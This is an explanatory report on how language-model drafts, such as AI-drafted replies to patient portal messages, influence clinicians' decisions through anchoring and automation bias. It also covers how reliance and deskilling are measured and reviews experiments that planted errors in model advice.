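# How a language model's draft in the middle of a workflow affects later decisions and skills

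## Drafts, reviewers and the older research on automation

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Hospitals, companies and courts now use these models to write replies, condense files or assign scores, which a person or another program then acts on. Researchers study how far the model's output shifts the later decision towards it, and how working from that output for months affects people's judgement. Much of their vocabulary comes from experiments on estimation in the 1970s and studies of plant operators and pilots over the following two decades.

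### A message to the clinic

Patients' messages to their doctors are a convenient example because health systems already use language models to draft many of the replies. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, announced a pilot of model-drafted replies in April 2023, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* (American Society of Nephrology, 2025) describes broad rollouts since then. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of the practice. Most of the live pilots used GPT-4, an OpenAI model several generations behind the current ones.

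A patient sends a message through the clinic's online portal. The model receives the message, often with parts of the patient's record, and drafts a reply, which appears on the doctor's screen. The doctor either edits the draft and sends it or writes a new reply from scratch.

Suppose the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Her knee hurts, and she asks whether she can take ibuprofen, a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. In the last line she adds that her stools have been dark all week, which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut.

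The language model in this workflow is the *upstream model*, the one whose output goes to a later step. Its output is the *draft*, which can be anything the later step starts from. The most familiar form is a finished-looking text, but the model could instead produce a summary of the patient's record, a label such as "urgent", an urgency score from 1 to 10, or a recommended answer ("no ibuprofen, offer paracetamol"). The doctor is the *downstream decision-maker*, the person or program that receives the draft and makes the final decision. If the clinic's booking software reserves a same-day appointment for every message labelled "urgent", the software is the downstream decision-maker, and no person checks the label before the appointment is booked.

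### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a value or answer seen beforehand. The standard demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The experimenters asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get an irrelevant number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the true figure was above or below that number, then gave their own estimate. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

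Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the value in front of them, adjust it in the direction they think is right, and stop too soon. The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw the multiplication written upwards from 1, and 2,250 among those who saw it written downwards from 8. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time to multiply only the first few numbers, and starting from that partial result kept their estimates too low.

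Unlike a wheel of fortune, a draft usually contains information. A doctor who moves towards a good draft is behaving sensibly, so a shift alone doesn't prove a mistake. The wheel experiment shows that people shift even when they have no reason to.

The order of events therefore matters. In *model-first* order, the doctor sees the model's output before recording a judgement, and in *human-first* order, the doctor records a judgement first. The clinic's workflow is model-first by default. Even a doctor who dislikes the draft and writes a fresh reply has usually read the draft already, although the clinic's usage figures will count it as unused.

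### Automation bias and its two errors

Anchoring does not require trust, since even a number from a wheel of fortune can influence people's estimates. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence that contradicts it. In *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described how the machine's messages come to serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, the pilot reads the message on the display instead of looking at the engine instruments.

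An *error of commission* is acting on wrong automated output. A doctor commits one by sending a model's draft that says ibuprofen is fine with food when the patient's record includes warfarin. An *error of omission* is missing something because the automated output did not mention it. If the draft correctly warns against ibuprofen but leaves out the patient's dark stools, the doctor might fix the greeting and send it without asking about them.

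Proofreading is a poor way to catch the omission, because every sentence in that reply is true. A doctor could check each one against the record and still send a dangerous answer, because the omission is apparent only when somebody goes back to the patient's message.

Experimenters usually rely on a *planted error*, a mistake they put into a draft on purpose to see whether reviewers catch it. Mistakes also occur naturally. Hu and colleagues summarize a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues that used invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

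An *override*, which is a narrower event than either error, occurs when a decision-maker has the correct answer, sees the draft, and abandons that answer. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of an older computerized diagnostic system in which clinicians did this in 6% of cases. Researchers can observe an override directly only in human-first order, where they know what the person thought before seeing the draft. The count excludes cases in which a doctor would have answered correctly but never formed an opinion.

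### From control rooms to clinics

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the argument that later writers keep returning to. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial process plants, observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. By the time an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so the job requires more skill than ordinary manual running did, and the operator has had less practice.

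She writes that operators lose fine control of a process without practice. Their knowledge of the plant develops only through use and feedback, and the more often they use it, the more easily they can recall it. Operators also keep track of what the process is currently doing. This picture takes time to build, so people who ran plants by hand would come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. The clinic is roughly similar, in that a doctor who searches the record to write a reply will come across things about the patient that a doctor who only reads a drafted reply may miss.

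*Deskilling* is the loss, through disuse, of an ability a person once had. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run plants by hand and were, in her phrase, "riding on their skills". Their successors would not have those skills. This is *failure to acquire skill*, where a person never develops an ability because a tool did the work that would have given them practice. She thought computer advice was a weak remedy, since an operator who follows it reacts more slowly and gets no practice in thinking the problem through.

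Bainbridge's claim rests more on argument than on measurement. She drew on studies of vigilance and operator training, but she had no figures for the same operators before and after automation. Doctors are also not quite in the same position as her operators, since a doctor who edits drafted replies in the evening has probably spent the day examining patients.

In the 1990s, researchers used simulated cockpits to measure how automated aids affect people's work. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of work with Kathleen Mosier, describes the clearest experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map, and they pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. One group had an automated aid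 that announced these events and displayed the right response, while the other had only the instruments.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and displayed a wrong instruction for six more. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but missing 2.44 out of six means an accuracy of 59%.) Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed all six.

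Adding a second crew member did not solve the problem. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in crews of two, varied their training, and added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half of them. Participants still missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, whatever the condition. In one simulator study of professional pilots from this line of research, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, though in interviews the same pilots said they would only have reduced its power to idle.

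In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained these findings through attention. In this literature, complacency means that people detect a system's failures less well than they would doing the task by hand. They found that it arises when people have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People pay the least attention to a system that nearly always works, because it seems to need the least. They considered automation bias closely related, because the person either does not look at the contradicting evidence or looks without taking it in. It affects experts as well as beginners, and training does not easily remove it.

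If that is right, then as tools improve and make fewer errors, reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), a study of software that warns doctors about drug errors, makes this point and adds that clinicians may come to leave error detection entirely to the software, which would make a second layer of checking the only one.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is a systematic review of research on clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, diagnoses or recommendations about a particular patient. Most of the studies reported better overall performance with the software, but according to the review, evaluators often failed to notice the new errors that came with it. Inexperience, low confidence in one's own ability and heavy workload all made people more likely to follow the software when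 it was wrong. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases.

Alberdi et al. (2009) argued that terms such as "over-reliance" reflect a misunderstanding of the causes and lead managers to prescribe training where it may not help. Somebody who follows a usually reliable aid under uncertainty may be judging reasonably and getting unlucky. The causes are still disputed. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss one account in which people use the aid's output as a mental shortcut and another in which they trust the aid too much. Skitka's students fit the shortcut account better, because they underestimated the aid's reliability, at about 81% when it was 94%,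 and still followed its wrong instructions. However, they gave these estimates in a questionnaire after the flights, when they had already seen the aid fail.

### What a written draft adds

Almost all of this older evidence concerns aids with a very small output, such as an alarm, a recommended button or a suggested diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, contrasts conventional instruments, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, with AI systems that supply the interpretation. A drafted reply goes further by also supplying the wording, the selection of facts and the reasons. An alarm about warfarin and ibuprofen leaves the doctor to decide how serious the interaction is, what else to ask and how to put it to the patient, and a risk score leaves nearly as much to decide.

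It is laborious to disagree with only part of a draft. A pilot can ignore an alarm, but a doctor who doubts one sentence of a drafted reply has to work out which other sentences depend on it. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a letter can look complete even when it leaves out a question it should have asked.

The agreement between the parts of a draft may also mislead readers. Tversky and Kahneman described an "illusion of validity", in which people grow more confident when their pieces of information agree, even if the pieces agree only because they are redundant. A draft's facts, reasons and conclusion all come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is true, though a reader could easily take it for stronger evidence. This is an inference from the older work, and an experiment on drafts could disprove it.

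The means of checking also change. Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges beside it that were always right. The doctor with a drafted reply can check it against the patient's message and record. But if the draft is a summary of the record, a doctor short of time may rely on it without opening the record to check it. This is *displacement*, the removal or neglect of a step, a reader or a tool once a draft is available. Another example would be a clinic that stops having a nurse read incoming messages because the model now labels them. Displacement can happen even when the draft has no errors.

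### Influence, harm and skill

The evidence concerns whether the draft changes the decision, whether it makes the decision worse, and whether the person's unaided skill changes. A study that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

Researchers test whether a draft changes decisions by comparing people who saw it with people who saw a different draft or none. The wheel of fortune experiment isolates this effect, because the number had no bearing on the right answer and any shift in people's answers was due to seeing it. With real drafts, the comparison is little help in judging harm unless someone also establishes which decisions were right.

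Skitka's experiment shows that an aid can influence people's decisions, and lead them into errors, without doing harm overall. Students with the aid made errors that the other group hardly made, yet they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the gain and loss per event stayed the same, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than roughly one event in five. They would probably not stay the same, since people check a tool more when it fails often. Still, the calculation explains why a model's drafts can do serious harm in an experiment where most of them contain planted errors, while the same model improves results in a clinic where fewer drafts are bad.

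Neither comparison measures unaided skill, because the people tested in both still have the tool. In colonoscopy figures that Sánchez collects, software that marks possible growths on the screen raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% of patients in a randomized trial. In a separate before-and-after study, doctors' unaided detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used such software routinely. The software was an image detector, not a language model, and the drop could have other causes. But a hospital that measured only assisted performance could not have seen the drop.

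Deskilling and failure to acquire skill also require different tests. To test for deskilling, researchers need to measure the same experienced doctors before and after they start using drafts. New doctors who fail to acquire a skill have no earlier skill level to measure, so researchers have to compare those who learned to answer patients using drafts with those who learned without them.

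## Theory: why a draft shifts a judgement, and how to measure the shift

Suppose the clinic's model labels the warfarin patient's message "routine". The doctor would have called the message urgent if she hadn't seen the label, but she leaves the label as it is. Psychologists and computer scientists offer four main explanations. She may have started from "routine" and not moved far enough from it, or she may have noticed mostly the facts that fitted it. She may have decided that checking wasn't worth the time. Or she may have reasoned, correctly, that the labels are usually right. All four could operate in the same decision, but they lead to different predictions about what would have helped her.

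### Four explanations of the shift

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too early. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* treats the early stop as reasonable, using a mathematical model of numerical estimation with limited time and mental effort. Each further step away from the anchor takes time, and a person stops when the gain in accuracy no longer justifies another step. People should therefore stay closer to the anchor when the penalty for taking time is higher, and move further from it when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, whether the experimenters supplied the anchor or the participants generated it. The model predicts the strongest anchoring when taking time is penalised and errors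 are not, as *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) points out. A doctor clearing her inbox after a full clinic is short of time, and she may never learn which of her replies were wrong. If this account is right, more time should help her, and *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) bases a remedy for AI-assisted decisions on that idea.

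Some evidence conflicts with the adjustment account. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022) cites an experiment in which mentally depleted people adjusted less, but its own participants did not anchor more strongly when they had just woken in the night. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* (2016) cites studies that looked for adjustment in the standard anchoring experiment and found no sign of it. Anchors also shift judgements when experimenters tell people to disregard them.

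The second explanation is selective search. Someone asked whether Germany's mean annual temperature is above or below 20°C will tend to consider whether it might be 20°C. She recalls things that fit, such as hot summers, and these influence her estimate. *Anchoring Revisited* (2014) calls this the currently accepted explanation. On this account, the label "routine" would lead the doctor to dwell on the sore knee and the common question about painkillers. Extra time would help her little if she spent it the same way. Having to name a reason why the message might be urgent would help more. Selective memory probably doesn't explain all anchoring, though. *Perceptual anchoring effects* (2023) reports anchoring in estimates of proportions that people could see, where they had no need to search their memory.

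Anchoring has a large effect, whatever the mechanism. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one, and the gap remains large after corrections for publication bias. The effect shrinks or vanishes when the number is only incidentally in view, but a reviewer can't treat a draft as incidental because her job is to consider it as a possible answer.

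The third explanation, argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of accepting it, which is close to zero. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI (not a language model). In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation from the AI. In hard mazes, where the explanation saved more work, people who had one accepted fewer wrong answers. They accepted fewer still when explanations were easier to check or when correct answers earned higher pay. The doctor would therefore check more if each sentence of a draft linked to the relevant line of the record. A banner with a reminder to be careful would not change the effort of checking or the reward.

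*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates how a group can also stop checking an AI's answers over time without anyone deciding that it should. Each person can accept an answer, spend effort checking it or work alone. People who accept answers learn less about how good the AI is than people who check, and what they do learn tends to be too optimistic. People also copy neighbours who skip the check.

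The last explanation is reasonable deference, which requires no bias. If the model is right more often than the doctor, she should move towards its judgement. Studies of advice suggest that people tend to give an adviser's judgement less weight than their own, and according to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the evidence so far shows no difference between human and artificial advisers. This seems at odds with the behaviour of the pilots and students who followed faulty automated aids. One possible reason is that people in advice experiments often have an opinion before they hear the advice, whereas a reviewer who sees the model's draft first may never form one.

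### When following a wrong draft is the right policy

Suppose the doctor and the model disagree about 100 messages. The model is right on 80 of them and the doctor on the other 20, but nothing on the screen helps her tell which are which. Her best policy is to follow the model every time, which makes her wrong 20 times. A study that counts every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance would record 20 failures, although any other policy would have led to more errors.

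*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms in a way that avoids this. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. The appropriate level is the one a perfectly rational person with the same information would choose, and over-reliance means exceeding it. The paper then splits the loss in performance into *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong cases. If the patient's record did show which 20 labels were wrong, the doctor could follow exactly 80 labels, the appropriate number, and still do badly by picking the wrong 80. Telling her to trust the model less would not help her pick the right ones.

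Decision theory provides a baseline for judging when a draft has done harm. Extra information cannot worsen the expected result for someone who is free to ignore it, because she can always decide as she would have without it (Blackwell, 1953; Howard, 1966). If doctors do worse on average with drafts than the same doctors do without them, they used the drafts badly. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this baseline to language models that receive drafts from other models.

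The result concerns averages, and a perfectly rational doctor will sometimes drop a correct answer because a usually reliable model disagreed, so one such case does not prove a mistake in reasoning. The baseline also assumes that ignoring a draft takes no time or effort. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) notes that advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts that judgement, and that experts in high-stakes work spend considerable time reconciling the two. A draft can therefore take up a doctor's time without changing the quality of their decisions.

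Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express the baseline as an equation in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. The gain from assistance equals the value of what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for using the assistance badly. The first term is never negative, so assistance does harm only when the penalty is larger. This can happen even if the AI is accurate, because an accurate AI may tell an expert little that she didn't already know.

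### The arithmetic of review

The effect of reviewing drafts depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong drafts the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right drafts she spoils. Then

final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first term is the errors she lets through and the second is the errors she adds. In an illustrative set of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong (*e* = 0.10) and the reviewer spoils 1% of the 900 right ones (*f* = 0.01), which adds 9 errors. If she corrects 80 of the wrong drafts, 20 get through and the final error rate is 2.9%. If she corrects only 35, 65 get through and the rate is 7.4%.

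| Wrong drafts (*e*) | Share corrected (*d*) | Final error after review | Error if nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.9% | 10% |
| 10% | 35% | 7.4% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 20.2% | 30% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.8% | 2% |

Suppose the reviewer would be wrong 20% of the time working alone. Even the weaker checker, who misses 65 of every 100 wrong drafts, makes fewer errors with the model as long as fewer than about 30% of its drafts are wrong.

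A better model can also make up for weaker checking. In the last row, the reviewer catches only one wrong draft in ten, yet the final error is slightly lower than with the careful reviewer and the worse model. But her review now leaves more errors than sending the drafts unread, because she spoils more good drafts than she corrects bad ones. She would need to correct about half of the wrong drafts for her review to reduce errors at this model error rate. A reviewer who barely looks will probably also spoil fewer good drafts, so *f* may fall along with *d*. The formula also counts every error equally, which a clinic should not do if the remaining errors include missed bleeding.

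*d* will probably fall as models improve, as the older research on automation suggests. A reviewer who spends two minutes checking each draft spends 20 minutes for each wrong draft she encounters when 10% are wrong, and 100 minutes when 2% are. If she weighs the time spent checking against the errors she could find, she should check less. Her experience also pushes her to check less. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge who follows an algorithm less as she sees it make more mistakes, so she follows it most when mistakes are rare. Raji and Liu assume this behaviour and do not measure it, and it requires the judge to find out when the algorithm was wrong. A doctor who never learns her patients' outcomes will see even fewer errors than the model makes.

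The value of *d* also depends on which drafts are wrong. Suppose the doctor reviewing the drafts ignores them and works every case afresh. If her 20% error rate is the same on the cases the model gets wrong as on the rest, she will get 80% of the model's wrong cases right, which could be where *d* = 0.80 comes from. But if she and the model find the same messages difficult, she might be wrong about 60% of the cases the model gets wrong. Then *d* is 0.40 even though she ignores the draft, and with 10% wrong drafts the final error is 6.9%. If she and the model fail on exactly the same cases, she catches none of the wrong drafts.

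When a doctor and a model rely on the same evidence, their agreement can also create an illusion of validity. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One positive finding raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while two independent ones raise it to 83.1%. But if both findings come from the same X-ray, read in the same way, the second adds nothing, so the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the findings as independent will wrongly estimate it at 83.1%. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

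Amin and colleagues calculate the effect of this mistake. In their model, a doctor who makes it still benefits from the AI if she already has less than half of the AI's information. If she has more than half, a weak AI makes her decisions worse. In one case they plot, she has 67% of the AI's information, and her own evidence is as precise as her background knowledge (precision here means how tightly estimates cluster around the truth). By their formulas, the AI makes her decisions worse if it is less than about 0.68 times as precise as her own evidence. Between about 0.68 and 1.10 times, the doctor and the AI together do better than either alone. Above that, the AI alone would do better than the two together. If she has more than 75% of the AI's information, the pair is not the best option at any level of AI precision.

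When a model drafts a reply, its information probably overlaps heavily with the doctor's, since both read the same message and record. The doctor's main advantage is what she knows from seeing the patient. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which people improved more with an AI model that had more information they lacked. A model that scores higher on its own doesn't necessarily help people more.

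### Weight of advice and override rate

For numerical judgements, researchers usually measure the shift by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (draft's value − first estimate).

If the doctor scores a message 4 out of 10 for urgency, the model scores it 8, and she settles on 5, she has moved a quarter of the way to the model's score, so her weight on that score is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she kept her own score, and 1 means she adopted the model's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if she combines estimates rationally and believes the model is *r* times as precise as her own first estimate, her weight should be r/(1 + r). A weight of 0.5 would then imply that she considers the two equally precise, and 0.75 that she considers the model three times as precise.

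The measure is unreliable when the draft is close to the first estimate. For example, a doctor who starts at 4, sees 4.2 and ends at 5 gets a weight of 5. The weight is negative if she moves away from the draft. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (2021) uses the same ratio to score anchoring (the printed formula has its sign reversed) and discards the 12.57% of observations outside the range from 0 to 1. The ratio is calculated the same way for arbitrary anchors and good advice, so it does not distinguish a mistaken shift from a sensible one.

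A person can't move a quarter of the way towards a label or a recommended answer, so researchers count changed answers instead. The *override rate* is the share of correct first answers that people abandon after they see the draft. Suppose a doctor starts with 100 correct answers, sees a wrong draft on 10 of them, and abandons 4 of those 10 for the draft's answer. Her override rate is 4% across all her correct answers, which measures the harm in ordinary work. The rate is 40% if we count only the 10 cases where the draft was wrong, which measures how often she gives in to a wrong draft.

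*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) uses a related idea, *counterfactual harm*, for cases in which an AI's error leads a person to give up a correct answer. In its experiment, people counted shapes with an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some dropped correct counts when the assistant failed to support those counts. The paper also measures rescue, in which the assistant helps someone whose first answer was wrong, a gain that a study reporting only overrides leaves out.

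### Four effects of repeated use

Weight of advice and the override rate describe single decisions. But a doctor who reviews drafts for a year may change how she reviews them, and perhaps how well she works without them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that distinguish these changes.

Y(past, now) is the average quality of outcomes at a given moment. "Past" is 1 if the decision-makers had assistance on all earlier cases and 0 if they never had it. "Now" is 1 if they have it on the present case and 0 if they don't. The last column uses invented figures in which doctors are right 80% of the time if they have never had the tool, 90% when they first use it, 86% after long use, and 74% when they lose it after long use.

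| Effect | Formula | In words | Example (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | Always assisted, compared with never assisted | +6 |
| Immediate (δ) | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | Assisted for the first time now, compared with never assisted | +10 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | Always assisted, compared with assisted for the first time now | −4 |
| Skilling (λ) | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | Assisted until now and then not, compared with never assisted | −6 |

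The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. A hospital that saw only the +6 would miss that the tool had started at +10 and was getting less useful. If the tool instead did harm at first, and the harm faded as doctors learned to use it, training before launch would be the natural remedy. A benefit may shrink because doctors accept everything the tool suggests or because they have started to ignore good advice. The signs of the two effects are the same in both cases, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which is happening.

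The skilling effect can be negative even if nobody has lost any skill, although Wang and Baiocchi say that a negative value suggests deskilling. The doctors in the comparison group practise without the tool for the whole period, so if they improved and the assisted doctors did not, the effect would be negative. For trainees, that would be a failure to acquire skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) makes the same point about people who check factual claims with AI, and proposes comparing them separately with people who practise unaided and with people who get no extra practice.

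Trattner also warns against reading a drop in performance when a tool is removed as lost skill. In the invented example, the doctors fall from 86% to 74% when they lose the tool. Doctors who never used it score 80%, so 6 of the 12 points are help the first group no longer has, and only the other 6 may be lost skill. This report later covers studies that measured skill changes by taking the tool away.

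### Why switching assistance on and off can mislead

One way to run a trial is to choose at random, for each case, whether the decision-maker sees the algorithm's output. Raji and Liu discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw an algorithm's risk score for defendants with even case numbers and no score for the others. Comparing the judge with herself removes differences between judges, but the design works only if seeing a score in one case doesn't affect how she decides the next.

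Suppose a judge likes to treat defendants consistently, and starts following the scores only once she sees them in more than 60% of cases. In an experiment that shows her scores in half of her cases, she ignores them all, and the experiment finds no effect. When the court introduces scores for every case, she follows them all. The 60% figure is invented, but the threshold rule is one of the behaviours that Raji and Liu model. The original researchers tested whether earlier cases affected later ones in Dane County and found no evidence that they did, though they acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

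Wang and Baiocchi calculate how far a trial misestimates a tool's benefit when users' behaviour changes gradually. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and doctors who use it on every case eventually agree with it 20 percentage points more often than at first. Because the algorithm is usually right, this habit raises their accuracy by 16 points. In a trial that assists them on a random half of cases, they develop only half the habit and gain 8 points, so the trial understates the benefit of a full launch by 8 points. If the doctors instead grow tired of the algorithm's mistakes and start to ignore it, the trial overstates the benefit. And if using the tool erodes their unaided skill, the unassisted cases no longer show how well doctors would perform if they had never used it.

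Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered trial instead, the *stepped double wedge*, which randomizes doctors rather than cases. Some doctors always have the tool, some never do, some start without it and receive it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. Researchers measure the immediate effect by comparing doctors who have just received the tool with doctors who have never had it, and the skilling effect by comparing doctors who have just lost it with that same group. Each comparison is between doctors at the same point in time, so a change in the patients or the season affects both groups equally. The design assumes that doctors don't influence one another. Where they do, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole sites.

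A staggered trial has to be larger, because each schedule needs its own doctors and differences between doctors make the estimates noisier. In simulations where doctors gradually came to agree with the algorithm more, the staggered trial needed at least roughly 175 doctors to estimate the global effect more accurately than the case-by-case trial when this habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers. Researchers who need only the global effect may therefore do better with a biased design in a small trial, but they cannot estimate the other three effects that way without extra assumptions about behaviour.

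That review covered 274 randomized trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the algorithm was removed. Three-quarters took place in laboratories or used invented cases, so even those 51 may reveal little about the effects of a year's use in a clinic. The formal results also assume a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision. A language model writes free text that depends on what the user asks, and it may adapt to the user over time. So in a trial of drafted replies, a change in the doctor's results could come from the doctor, the model or both.

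## Experiments in which clinicians see model advice or drafts

Researchers have given doctors wrong diagnoses, drafted messages and radiology reports, and in most experiments the doctors did worse when the advice was wrong. How much we can infer about ordinary practice depends largely on what the researchers compared these doctors with.

### Wrong diagnoses and wrong drafts

An influential experiment from 2023 involved no language model at all. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports the results by experience:

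| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the radiologists may not have been deferring to AI in particular.

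Qazi and colleagues tested written advice from a language model in a randomized trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions, and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors saw recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases, while the other half saw the model's original recommendations.

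According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each one, choosing the best one and proposing next steps. The average score was 84.9% for doctors with error-free advice and 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of their top-choice diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

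These averages cover all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in each case where it appeared. The drop was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

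Training did not prevent the effect, but as Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so we don't know how much worse untrained doctors would have done. The same group has since tested accuracy warnings as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Epocrates reports that for each erroneous draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address the problem adequately. The doctors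 sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

In roughly another quarter of cases, then, doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treats an edit as proof of careful review would wrongly count these replies as carefully reviewed. Ninety percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

Reviewers in Biro and colleagues' experiment let most of these errors through. But no comparison group wrote replies from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether the clinic would send fewer bad replies without the drafts.

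### When the software misses something

In image reading, the equivalent of an omission is a cancer that the software fails to mark. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI was an image detector, not a language model. Each reader examined 60 mammograms with and without the AI's marks. The set included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

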